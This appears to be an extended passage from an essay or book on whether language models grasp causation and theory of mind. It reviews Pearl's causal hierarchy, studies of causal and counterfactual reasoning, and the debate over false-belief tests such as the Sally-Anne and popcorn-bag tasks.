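The lowest level is association, written P(y|x), the probability of y given that we observe x. For example, a shop may know that toothpaste buyers often buy floss. The next level is intervention, written P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if we set x from outside. If the shop uses its sales records to predict the effect of doubling the price of toothpaste, it may be wrong, because earlier price rises may have come when toothpaste was scarce everywhere. The highest level is counterfactuals, written P(yₓ|x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. An example is the question of what Joe, who left college after two years, would earn if he had finished, given his current salary.

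An invented example shows how far apart the first two levels can be. Some villagers pray for rain, mostly during droughts, and their prayers have no effect on the weather. There is a drought in 30 per cent of seasons. The villagers pray in 80 per cent of droughts but in only 10 per cent of other seasons. Droughts tend to break, so rain follows 50 per cent of them, whereas it follows only 20 per cent of other seasons. Over 1,000 seasons, we would expect these numbers:

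| | Seasons with prayer | Rain followed | Seasons without prayer | Rain followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 240 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| No drought | 70 | 14 | 630 | 126 |
| Total | 310 | 134 | 690 | 156 |

Rain followed 134 of the 310 seasons with prayer, so P(rain|prayer) is about 0.43. Without prayer the figure is about 0.23. Someone who saw only these figures might well think that prayer works. But suppose a king orders the villagers to pray every season. His order doesn't create any droughts, so rain still follows 150 of the 300 droughts and 140 of the other 700 seasons. That is 290 of 1,000 seasons, so P(rain|do(prayer)) is 0.29. The probability of rain would also be 0.29 if he banned prayer.

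A historian who has records of prayer and rain, but not of droughts, could explain her records just as well by supposing that prayer brings rain. Her model would give rain a probability of 0.43 after prayer and 0.23 otherwise, which fits the records perfectly. It would also predict 0.43 under the king's order, which is wrong, and a million more seasons of the same records wouldn't reveal the mistake. Even adding records of the droughts wouldn't be enough, because a model in which prayer causes droughts and droughts bring rain would reproduce every number in the table. We reject that model because we already know prayers don't cause droughts.

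In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) presented the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, according to which complete knowledge of how variables are associated is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved that the exceptions form a "meager" set, a topological term for a negligibly small one.

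The theorem is about what we can infer without causal assumptions. If the historian has records of the droughts and assumes that drought influences both prayer and rain, that neither of them influences drought, and that nothing else influences both, she can use a formula that Pearl gives for such cases:

P(rain|do(prayer)) = P(rain|prayer, drought) × P(drought) + P(rain|prayer, no drought) × P(no drought)

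This gives the right answer, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.29, without anyone having to order a prayer. She can get the numbers from the records, but she has to get her assumptions about what influences what from somewhere else.

There is a similar gap below the top level. Suppose a different king, in a country where prayer does work, tosses a coin each season to decide whether people pray. It rains in 43 per cent of the seasons with prayer and 23 per cent of those without. After a season in which people pray and it rains, he wants to know whether it would have rained anyway. If prayer only ever adds rain, it would have rained anyway in about half of the rainy seasons with prayer. But if prayer causes rain in some seasons and prevents it in others, it could be that none of them would have had rain without prayer. He can't tell from his experiment which is true, because he can't run the same season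 again without the prayer.

Pearl concluded that deep learning belongs on the bottom level, alongside textbook curve-fitting. He argued that a system stays on that level whatever property of the observed data it optimises, as long as it makes "no reference to the world outside the data". He wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met before, such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes.

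### The parrot and the encyclopedia

Chatbots can now answer questions about a ban on cigarettes at length. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) explain such answers by a "loop hole" in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. An observer needs causal assumptions to reach causal conclusions, but data made up of sentences can contain those assumptions.

Zečević and colleagues compare two ways of finding out that higher places are colder. You could record the altitude and temperature of many cities and mountains and work out the relationship, or you could read the Wikipedia article. A system that learns to predict text takes the second route. It learns correlations between statements of causal facts, like any other pattern in language. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it relies on these correlations, and so merely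 repeats causal knowledge that people have written down. This would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since people also write down many false causal claims.

Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning from the measurements is arguably what we mean by "understanding", and that reading the article lacks this component. But the measurements alone are on the bottom level. They show that high places tend to be cold, which is as compatible with cold raising the ground as with altitude lowering the temperature. Zečević and colleagues infer the right direction from them by assuming a linear relationship with a particular kind of random noise. The article states the direction, so on this point its reader starts with better information than the person taking the measurements.

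Their conclusion that language models "cannot be causal" is also in tension with their own definition. They count a model as causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about interventions, wherever it got that fact, so a model that had merely memorised the fact would qualify. Their conclusion is more plausible as the claim that language models can repeat the causal facts in their training text but can't work out new ones.

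The first part of that claim doesn't distinguish parrots from people, because people also get most of their causal knowledge from others. You probably believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having run a study, and reading about the evidence didn't reduce it to a correlation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point about internet text in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Such text includes reports of what happened when somebody *did* something, from clinical trials to a forum post by a man who stopped a leak by replacing a valve on his boiler. A system that learns passively from these reports is still learning from the results of interventions.

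Someone can know a causal fact from testimony without understanding it well. A child who has heard that smoking causes cancer may not know whether quitting at fifty helps. To find out whether a model is like this child, we need to ask it about cases that its training didn't cover.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to do science just by studying other people's experiments. They built an artificial world with five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The pattern of influences changes in every episode. In the first part of an episode, a player can set each variable and see what happens to the rest. In the second part, the player gets a target, such as making E as high as possible, and earns a reward for reaching it.

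An expert program played many episodes. It set each variable in turn, worked out the pattern, and then chose the best action for the target. The learner was a network built around a transformer, the design that language models use. During training, it only learned to predict the expert's moves and never played itself.

The researchers designed the training episodes so that D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated because something else affected both. They then let the learner play for itself in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E, and it earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than any of the cruder strategies the researchers checked, such as repeating whichever earlier move had produced the highest value of E, or following correlations.

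It is hard to call this reciting, because the learner found the connection between D and E by experiment and used it, though it had never acted before or seen D affect E. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the learner experimented on only those five, even when training had never included that combination of variables.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model that had learned only by predicting text. It had to change the features of objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could solve problems in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

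These results are consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the expert's moves were interventions and the learner could intervene for itself during the test. But they weaken the argument that a system must be limited to the bottom level of the hierarchy because it learned by predicting data. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations in text may supply the reference to the outside world that Pearl thought was missing.

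The artificial worlds were tiny, with few possible experiments, and the researchers had selected worked examples that helped Chinchilla do well on the first two features. A doctor who wants to know why a patient is tired doesn't start with a list of five variables and a way to change each one. Lampinen and colleagues also expect systems that act during training to generally develop better causal strategies than those that only watch.

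Many current systems do act. When the coding agent disables a line of the program and reruns the program to see whether the error disappears, it intervenes and observes the result. Developers also reward models during training for producing code that passes a check. Pearl describes a machine that makes no reference to anything outside its data, and whatever these systems lack, that description doesn't fit them well.

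### What an agent must know to cope with change

These experiments show what a particular kind of training can teach. Two mathematical results instead start from what an agent can do and show what it must have learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent copes well if its "regret" stays low, meaning its expected score is never far below the best possible. The changes are interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value or increasing it by a set amount, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions.

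Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there immediately, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The proof recovers the agent's causal model from the points at which it changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster in the first king's country says "rain" or "no rain" and scores a point if she is right. We tell her that a machine will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise the king will order everyone to pray. If q is very small, she should say "no rain", and as q increases, she should switch when the total chance of rain passes one half. Since prayer does nothing, the total chance is q + (1 − q) × 0.29, and she should switch when q reaches about 0.30. If she switches at about 0.12 instead, she is acting as if prayer raised the chance of rain to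 0.43. We can therefore work out from her switching point which causal model fits her decisions, even if she has never put it into words.

With enough questions like this, an observer can reconstruct the causal relationships and probabilities for everything that affects the agent's score. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always makes the best decision. If its decisions are slightly worse, the errors grow roughly in proportion to its regret, and some weak causal connections may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to cope with such changes.

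The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the things that determine its score, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather. It also assumes that some change in the environment would alter the best decision, since otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about the environment. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except for a few finely balanced ones where a variable has no effect on the expected score.

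Most of the agents people care about do affect their environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules can't change over time. The agent must be able to achieve a wide range of goals, each with up to n sub-goals in sequence. Its success rate on each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error no greater than

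√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose that a robot's grip works half the time, and that the robot achieves its goals at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible robot would. An observer can estimate how often the grip works by offering the robot a series of goals, each achievable in either of two incompatible ways, and seeing which way it chooses. If the robot performs this well on goals with 51 sub-goals, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.11. If it does so on goals with 501, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.03.

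Richens and colleagues also show that an agent interested only in the next step needs no such model, and that even an agent with distant goals may lack some causal knowledge. If two features of the environment occur together at each moment, the agent may be able to plan perfectly well without knowing which one influences the other, as long as nobody intervenes on just one of them. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with new conditions than to pursue new goals under the same conditions.

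Neither result shows whether a given language model understands causes. Both apply only to agents that meet a very high standard, and someone would have to show that the model meets it. An agent that copes with a smaller range of changes may have learned only part of the causal structure. The second result also requires that the agent can observe everything relevant, which a chatbot rarely can when it advises someone about their marriage or a faulty boiler.

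The results also concern what information the agent's choices contain, not how the agent produces them. An agent that looked up the best decision for every possible change in a huge table, like Block's machine, would satisfy the first theorem. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. An encoded model may be enough for an interpretationist, but a representationalist would want experiments like those on Othello-GPT, where changing the network's internal record of the board changed its moves. Richens and Everitt describe that record as much like a causal model.

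The theorems also don't imply that an agent that copes badly lacks a causal model. Such an agent might know how its environment works and still plan badly, like a driver who knows the town well but always leaves home too late.

### Working back to what is hidden

A counterfactual question about a case a model has never seen is a good test of whether it can go beyond recitation. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many supposed counterfactual tests are too easy because they tell the model everything about the situation. The model can then change one fact and work out the answer from the beginning, which requires reasoning about an intervention but not about a counterfactual.

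The paper's own problems require the model to infer a hidden value. Suppose a short program adds a secret whole number to the number you type, then doubles the result if the secret number is greater than five. You typed 1 and got 16. What would you have got if you had typed 3? To answer, you first work out that the secret number must be 7, since (1 + 7) × 2 = 16. You then replace the 1 with a 3 and get (3 + 7) × 2 = 20. In the easier version of the problem, the model is told at the start that the secret number is 7.

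Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were nearly perfect on the easier version of the coding problems. Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 25 to 40 per cent for leading models when the number was hidden. They counted an answer as fully correct only if it included every result that the evidence allowed. By this measure, o4-mini solved 76 per cent of the simple problems, 74 per cent of those with a certain kind of loop, and 42 per cent of those with several hidden numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 61, 47 and 59 per cent of the same three types, and GPT-4o solved 26, 4 and 42 per cent.

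Because both versions use the same program, the drop can't come from difficulty in reading code. Some of it could come from the extra arithmetic, especially when several hidden numbers fit the evidence. But in their written reasoning, some models also chose an arbitrary value for the hidden number when the problem looked too complicated. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family calculated more accurately than smaller ones but weren't consistently better at following the right steps.

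After reinforcement learning on the simple coding problems, a small Qwen model solved 68 per cent of them, up from 14 per cent. It also improved on word problems about things like office parties and school fundraisers, which it hadn't trained on. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions helped almost as much on the simple coding problems, but the improvement did not carry over to the word problems. This suggests that a network that starts out by predicting text can learn to reason about counterfactuals in a fairly general way, but not from every kind of training.

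All of these models now have successors, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) report in *CauSim* that language models still struggle with causal reasoning, even when the question describes all the relevant mechanisms. To prevent models from relying on what they had read, the researchers built causal systems whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. Training on these systems, which had nothing to do with medicine, improved the models' answers to medical questions.

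Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, tested several small, openly available models. They had each model answer a question, answer it again after a change, and answer it a third time after a second change that reversed the first. The first and third answers should match. On a set of school mathematics problems, most of the models gave correct answers more often than matching ones, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation. On a set of short programs, matching answers were generally more common than correct ones.

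Consistency is weaker evidence of causal reasoning than it seems. A model can give the same wrong answer twice, and in the usual version of this test, its first answer is available to it when it gives the third. One of the researchers' examples is the question of whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if it were a prime number. This tests whether a model can follow a strange supposition, but it has nothing to do with causes.

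Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) reviewed this kind of research in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* and found that advanced models do very well on simple counterfactual questions, which typically ask what would have happened if a single event had not occurred. The models do much worse when they have to judge how much each of several causes contributed to an event in a long text.

In some studies, GPT models inferred causes where there were none. One possible explanation is that people often write that one event led to another, but seldom write that two events were unrelated. You might tell a friend that a power cut ruined your dinner, but you wouldn't add that it had nothing to do with your headache. If this explanation is right, the models' training text included many descriptions of causes but too few of coincidences.

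The right answer to a causal question isn't always clear. Suppose a falling pan breaks a glass, but if the pan had missed, the cat would have knocked the glass off the table and broken it a second later. The pan caused the glass to break, even though the glass would have broken without it. So we can't define a cause simply as something without which the effect wouldn't have happened. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition that handles every such case.

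Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned 25 such puzzles into text and gave them to ChatGPT. They also ran some tests on DeepSeek and Gemini. They report that the chatbots could correctly identify the causes even in some cases that philosophers still argue about. To check the answers, they had to propose a new definition of "cause". They present the work as a small demonstration, not a statistical study.

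### Four definitions and their verdicts

Tom, who thought the chatbot was only repeating how stories about falling glasses usually end, was asking for success under new interventions. That is a reasonable requirement for a model that gives advice, since people often ask about things nobody has tried. The tests with hidden numbers measure only part of this ability, because the program states exactly what influences what, and the model reasons with a causal model it has been given. Someone who asks why her bread isn't rising also needs help finding the causal model.

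Other people would require that a system learn about causes by acting. Children learn a great deal this way, for instance by repeatedly dropping a spoon from a high chair. But we think astronomers understand what causes the tides, even though nobody has ever moved the Moon to see what would happen. A defender of the requirement can reply that astronomers have pushed and dropped other things, and that this is how they learned what a cause is. That is a plausible theory of how people acquire the concept, but it would take a further argument to show that there is no other way to acquire it. The learner that Lampinen and colleagues trained is some evidence that there is another way, since it learned how to experiment before it had ever acted.

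| What causal understanding requires | Verdict on language models | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to causal questions | Yes for many familiar questions, but less often for long texts with several causes | A system that only recited an encyclopedia could meet this definition |
| Success under new interventions | Partly, depending on the model and the task | Many tests describe the causal structure to the model, and the detailed scores are for older systems |
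| An internal causal model that the system uses | Not established for general language models | The two theorems cover only very capable agents, and they don't show that an agent uses its model |
| Learning by acting | No for a model trained only to predict text, and partly for agents that make changes and observe the results | Applied strictly, it would rule out much of what people know about causes |

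## Theory of mind: what passing the tests shows

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind". They chose the word "theory" because we can't observe mental states but use them to make predictions. If a woman leaves a meeting because she thinks it has finished, nobody can see that thought the way they could see a falling pan break a glass.

Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a man with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of his reach. They then offered her photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose that one, which suggested that she understood what the man wanted. But she could also have chosen it because she knew how to get bananas down, without thinking about the man.

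Several philosophers, including Dennett, saw that a test can't show whether a subject is tracking another person's beliefs if the two agree about the facts. If your flatmate's keys are on the hook and she knows it, you can predict where she will go just by knowing where the keys are. You only need to think about her beliefs when she is wrong. Psychologists therefore devised false-belief tasks, the best known of which dates from 1985.

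Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child has to remember where the marble was, notice that Sally didn't see it move, and work out that Sally still believes it is in the basket. The child also has to set aside their own knowledge that it is in the box, which most three-year-olds fail to do. Researchers usually also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

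A related task uses a container with the wrong thing in it, such as a crayon box full of sweets. The child looks inside and then has to say what someone who hasn't looked will think is there.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Most studies of theory of mind in language models have used tasks of these two kinds, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) started the public argument. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of his 40 tasks, a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90 per cent. Kosinski suggested that the models might have picked up theory of mind just by learning to predict text.

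In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would look in the basket.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing small details of these two stories. The changes should have altered the answer, but GPT-3.5 mostly went on giving the old one:

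| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing that depends on the label | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her what is in the bag | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
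| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is in its new place | Old place, 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks round the room | The cat is in its new place | Old place, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | The cat is in its new place | Old place, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in its new place | Old place, 99% |

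Ullman argued that we shouldn't just average such failures with the successes. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is over 99 per cent, but the one failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers rather than learning to multiply.

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, but he also made his own test much harder. In the revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each false-belief story came with three nearly identical stories in which the character should be right. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, and in another, a cousin tells her what it contains. Kosinski then made four more stories by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate, and asked two questions about each of the eight. A model solved the task only if it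 got all 16 answers right, which would happen about once in 65,000 attempts if it guessed between the two snacks each time.

GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 per cent to 60 when Kosinski revised the original stories, and to 20 when he added the new ones. Ullman was therefore right to distrust its earlier success. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95 per cent to 75. Kosinski compares that 75 per cent with the average score of six-year-olds across 178 studies, though the comparison is rough because those studies usually had an easier scoring rule. Still, it's hard to see how GPT-4 could have done so well by assuming that the character is always wrong or by always repeating the label.

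### What the transparent bag tests

Kosinski also questioned what the failures showed. Poor children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was. In the same way, a model might get the transparent bag wrong because it doesn't understand transparency. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story a little at a time and found some support for this. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

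That inference has two parts, though. One is that light passes through clear plastic, which is a fact about plastic. The other is that a person who sees popcorn in front of her knows that it is there, and this is a basic piece of theory of mind. A model that lacks only the first has a good excuse, but a model that lacks the second doesn't. Nor does transparency explain why GPT-3.5 got Mark wrong, since he moved the cat himself. (Ullman's version does add that neither man knows what happened in the room while he was away, which might make a careful reader wonder whether someone moved the cat again.)

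Ullman assumed that people would have no trouble with his changes. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving similarly altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. They still did better than the models, but if people with normal theory of mind can get these stories wrong, a model's failure on them is weaker evidence than it first appears.

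### An insult about curtains

Strachan and colleagues also tested abilities that false-belief tasks leave out. They used established tests of irony, hints, social blunders (faux pas) and stories involving things like misdirection, and compared three models with about 50 people on each test. All three models were nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones the researchers had written. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the misdirection stories, but worse on faux pas.

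In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no, since she would hardly have said this if she had known. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but it typically replied that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. The GPT models stated that the speaker did know in only two of their 349 answers to questions like this.

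GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa was thinking, or it might have inferred it but been unwilling to commit to an answer. To find out which, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered every question correctly. They conclude that it was being too cautious, perhaps because its developers had trained it not to state things without enough evidence. It had the competence to make the inference, but its performance didn't show this when it was asked directly.

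Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had the opposite result. It did worse than people on most of the other tests but beat them on faux pas, with an almost perfect score. The right answer in these stories was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always attributed ignorance would appear to understand them. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three forms, where the speaker's remark implied ignorance, knowledge, or neither.

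GPT-4's answers changed with the remark, much as people's did, although it was unsure more often. Llama 2 didn't distinguish stories that implied knowledge from neutral ones. It also reported an inappropriate remark in every story, whether or not there was one. Its high score on the original test therefore shows very little about theory of mind, while GPT-4's low score had concealed an ability.

### What Ana hopes that Ben thinks

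People can also think about what one person believes about another's beliefs. For example, Ana may hope that Ben thinks that Cara believes that Dan wants Eve to know about a party. That sentence attributes five mental states, and the reader's own judgement makes six, so psychologists would call this sixth-order theory of mind.

For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote seven short stories and asked people and models whether statements about them were true. The statements tested theory of mind from the second order to the sixth. The stories were kept out of the paper so that later models couldn't learn them. GPT-4 got 89 per cent right overall and people got 90. At the sixth order, GPT-4 got 93 per cent and people got 82.

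The sixth-order result is less impressive than it sounds. Each order had only 14 statements, each presented in four ways, so GPT-4's score amounts to 52 correct answers out of 56 and the human score to 46. That difference wasn't statistically significant. At the fifth order, people did significantly better, scoring 98 per cent to GPT-4's 82. The researchers also counted people as right whenever the majority was, using about 200 answers for each statement and over 29,000 in all, so the human score isn't that of a typical person.

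The grammar of these long sentences is also hard to follow. Street and colleagues suggest that this may hinder people but not GPT-4. If so, a model could beat people at the sixth order because it keeps track of clauses better, not because it understands Ana and Ben better.

Google's PaLM got 59 per cent, while Flan-PaLM, the same model with further training in following instructions, got 84. The further training may have brought out an ability to reason about minds. But PaLM answered "true" much more often when the question mentioned "true" before "false", so its lower score may simply reflect trouble with the question's wording.

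### Passing a test that everyone has read

All of these scores are now out of date, and GPT-3.5's failures don't show what language models can't do today. Discussions of the subject still rely on these results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates the dispute with GPT-4's performance on Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's changes to them.

A current model's success on Ullman's stories wouldn't show much either, because the stories have been public since 2023 and the model may have trained on them. In a footnote, Ullman apologised to future researchers for probably spoiling the stories by publishing them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call the general problem "training away". They imagine a machine that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Whenever it fails on a new problem,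 someone adds the answer to the table, so its score keeps rising without the machine ever learning to multiply.

When a developer keeps updating a commercial model, outsiders can't tell whether a better score comes from better reasoning or from more stored answers. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed. New stories also help, but a model that has learned the pattern of the Sally story could apply it to a new one about a man and his umbrella.

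A model could even succeed without using the pattern. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Swapping the two rooms would expose this, so Kosinski was right to include reversed stories.

### The same answers, or the same method?

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about these results partly because they mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Some ask whether a model that reads about someone's behaviour attributes the same mental states as people do. Others ask whether it infers them by the same computation. Those who report success have mostly compared models' answers with people's, as Kosinski and Street did. Those who report failure have mostly altered the stories to show that the model's method is unlike ours. Both groups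 can be right about the same model, although they may still disagree about how it would do on a new kind of story.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether an animal or a child recognises itself. The psychologist puts a red dot on the subject's forehead and sees whether it touches its own head when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but its success wouldn't show that the test is useless for children.

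Hu and colleagues prefer to define theory of mind by the computation behind behaviour, because social life is too varied for anyone to test every case. Nobody could check a calculator by trying every multiplication either. They recommend tests that change the situation but keep the principle. With one such test, AGENT, researchers can train a model on scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. They then show the model a person going through a hole in a barrier, to see whether it has learned that people save effort or has only learned about bridges.

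Defining the ability by the *human* computation is difficult because psychologists don't agree on what that computation is. We may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, imagine ourselves in the other person's place, or recognize mental states directly from visible cues such as a frown. Until this is settled, we can't say whether a model does the same. The requirement may also be too strict. Block's Martians, who think differently from humans, could presumably understand one another, so a model might have theory of mind by some non-human method, as long as it really kept track of who knew what.

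GPT-4 already had much of the ability in 2023 on the looser definition, at least when reading short stories, but nobody has shown that any language model has it on the stricter one. A 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that models' activations carry information about whether a character's belief is true or false. That's a start, but as with grammatical number, researchers would need to change this information and see whether the model's predictions about the character change too.

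### A test designed for children

Kosinski presented his results as showing that either the models have theory of mind or the tests psychologists have used for decades don't measure it. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for children and not for machines. A test is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and this depends partly on who is taking it. For example, a spelling test doesn't measure the spelling ability of a pupil who has a dictionary under the desk.

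When a child passes the Sally task, we know that she hasn't read hundreds of versions of the story, and we have reason to think that her mind works roughly as ours does. We can't assume either about a language model. Ullman adds that we use such background knowledge all the time. For example, we can ignore a recorded message telling us to have a nice day, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing and meant it.

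The task may also be hard for a child in a way it isn't for a model. A child watching the marble move has to resist her own view of the scene to answer correctly. Strachan and colleagues point out that a model with no body and no point of view may have nothing to resist. For such a model, Sally's belief could be one more fact in the story. If so, passing the test shows less about the model than it would about a three-year-old.

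The same mismatch can make a model fail unfairly. Experimenters usually act out the story for children with dolls, but a model reads it, and readers tend to assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. In one test item, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labeled as containing video. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and then she reads it. The right answer is that she believes her boss, but Hu and colleagues note that the word "confusingly" could lead a reader to expect her to be confused. The story ends with her reading the label, which might add to that impression. Models trained to be cooperative may pay even more attention to such hints than people do.

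A low score therefore needs as much investigation as a high one. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what else a task requires, such as knowledge of physics or a good memory, and test for those abilities separately. They also want researchers to measure how well people do on the task instead of assuming that people would get everything right.

### Infants and apes

One reply to Ullman is that his doubt also applies to apes and infants. In 2016, Krupenye and colleagues reported that apes watching a film looked towards the place where a man wrongly believed an object to be. The apes may have understood his belief, or they may only have learned that people go back to where they last saw things. Psychologists have had the same debate about infants, who are too young to answer questions but show what they expect by where they look. If a simple rule might explain the behaviour of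 apes, infants and machines, it seems unfair to count that possibility against only the machines.

The reply is right that a possible shortcut is not enough to dismiss a success, but shortcuts are more likely in some cases than in others. A language model's training data probably included descriptions of the Sally-Anne test, which no ape has read. We also have reasons apart from the tests to expect some of our abilities in apes and infants, because apes are our relatives and infants grow into people who understand false beliefs.

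Psychologists have also responded to these doubts by improving their experiments. When young children failed the standard task, researchers simplified it, and some of the children then showed signs of the ability. For apes, researchers looked for a situation in which the simple rule and an understanding of minds would lead to different behaviour. In 2019, Kano and colleagues let two groups of apes handle barriers that looked the same from a distance. Up close, one group could see through the barrier and the other couldn't. Both groups then watched a film in which a man went behind a similar barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes who had handled the opaque barrier looked towards where the man had last seen the object. A rule about people's movements can't easily explain this difference, because both groups saw the same film.

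Researchers could try something similar with a language model. They could invent a material, tell the model in one conversation that the material is transparent and in another that it is opaque, and then put Sam's popcorn in a bag made of it. They could check that the model had understood the material by first asking whether a person standing next to the bag could see what was inside. If the model had understood but still predicted that Sam would believe the label on the transparent bag, a misunderstanding of the material would not explain the mistake.

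## Theory of mind: must it be a causal theory of other minds?

A model that predicted Sam's belief correctly for both the opaque and the transparent bag would seem to know something about causes. Seeing popcorn makes Sam believe one thing, and reading a label can make her believe another. If theory of mind consists of causal knowledge like this, a system that doesn't understand causes can't have it, whatever it scores on false-belief tasks. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, builds a denial on this idea:

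1. LLMs can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. Theory of mind is a theory about what causes mental states and what they cause.
3. So LLMs have no theory of mind.
4. Speech acts, such as telling someone something or asking for it, require theory of mind.
5. So LLMs can't perform speech acts.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject 1, 2 or 4, none of which is a finding about how models handle stories about people.

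Tiehen takes the first premise from Pearl's argument that correlations alone can't reveal causes. His example is a real version of the praying villagers. According to church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836, rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view of language models is controversial, and is mainly interested in what follows from it. The main objection to Pearl's view is still that text contains more than correlations.

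### Pain, anxiety and nail-biting

The second premise comes from "theory-theory", the view that we understand other people roughly the way scientists understand the world. Scientists explained how some diseases spread by supposing that there were viruses, which nobody could see. Similarly, we explain what people do by supposing that they have beliefs and desires.

Tiehen illustrates this with a tiny theory of mind that makes three claims: bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Suppose that someone doesn't know what "pain" and "anxiety" mean. Using a method associated with the philosopher David Lewis, we can replace both words with variables:

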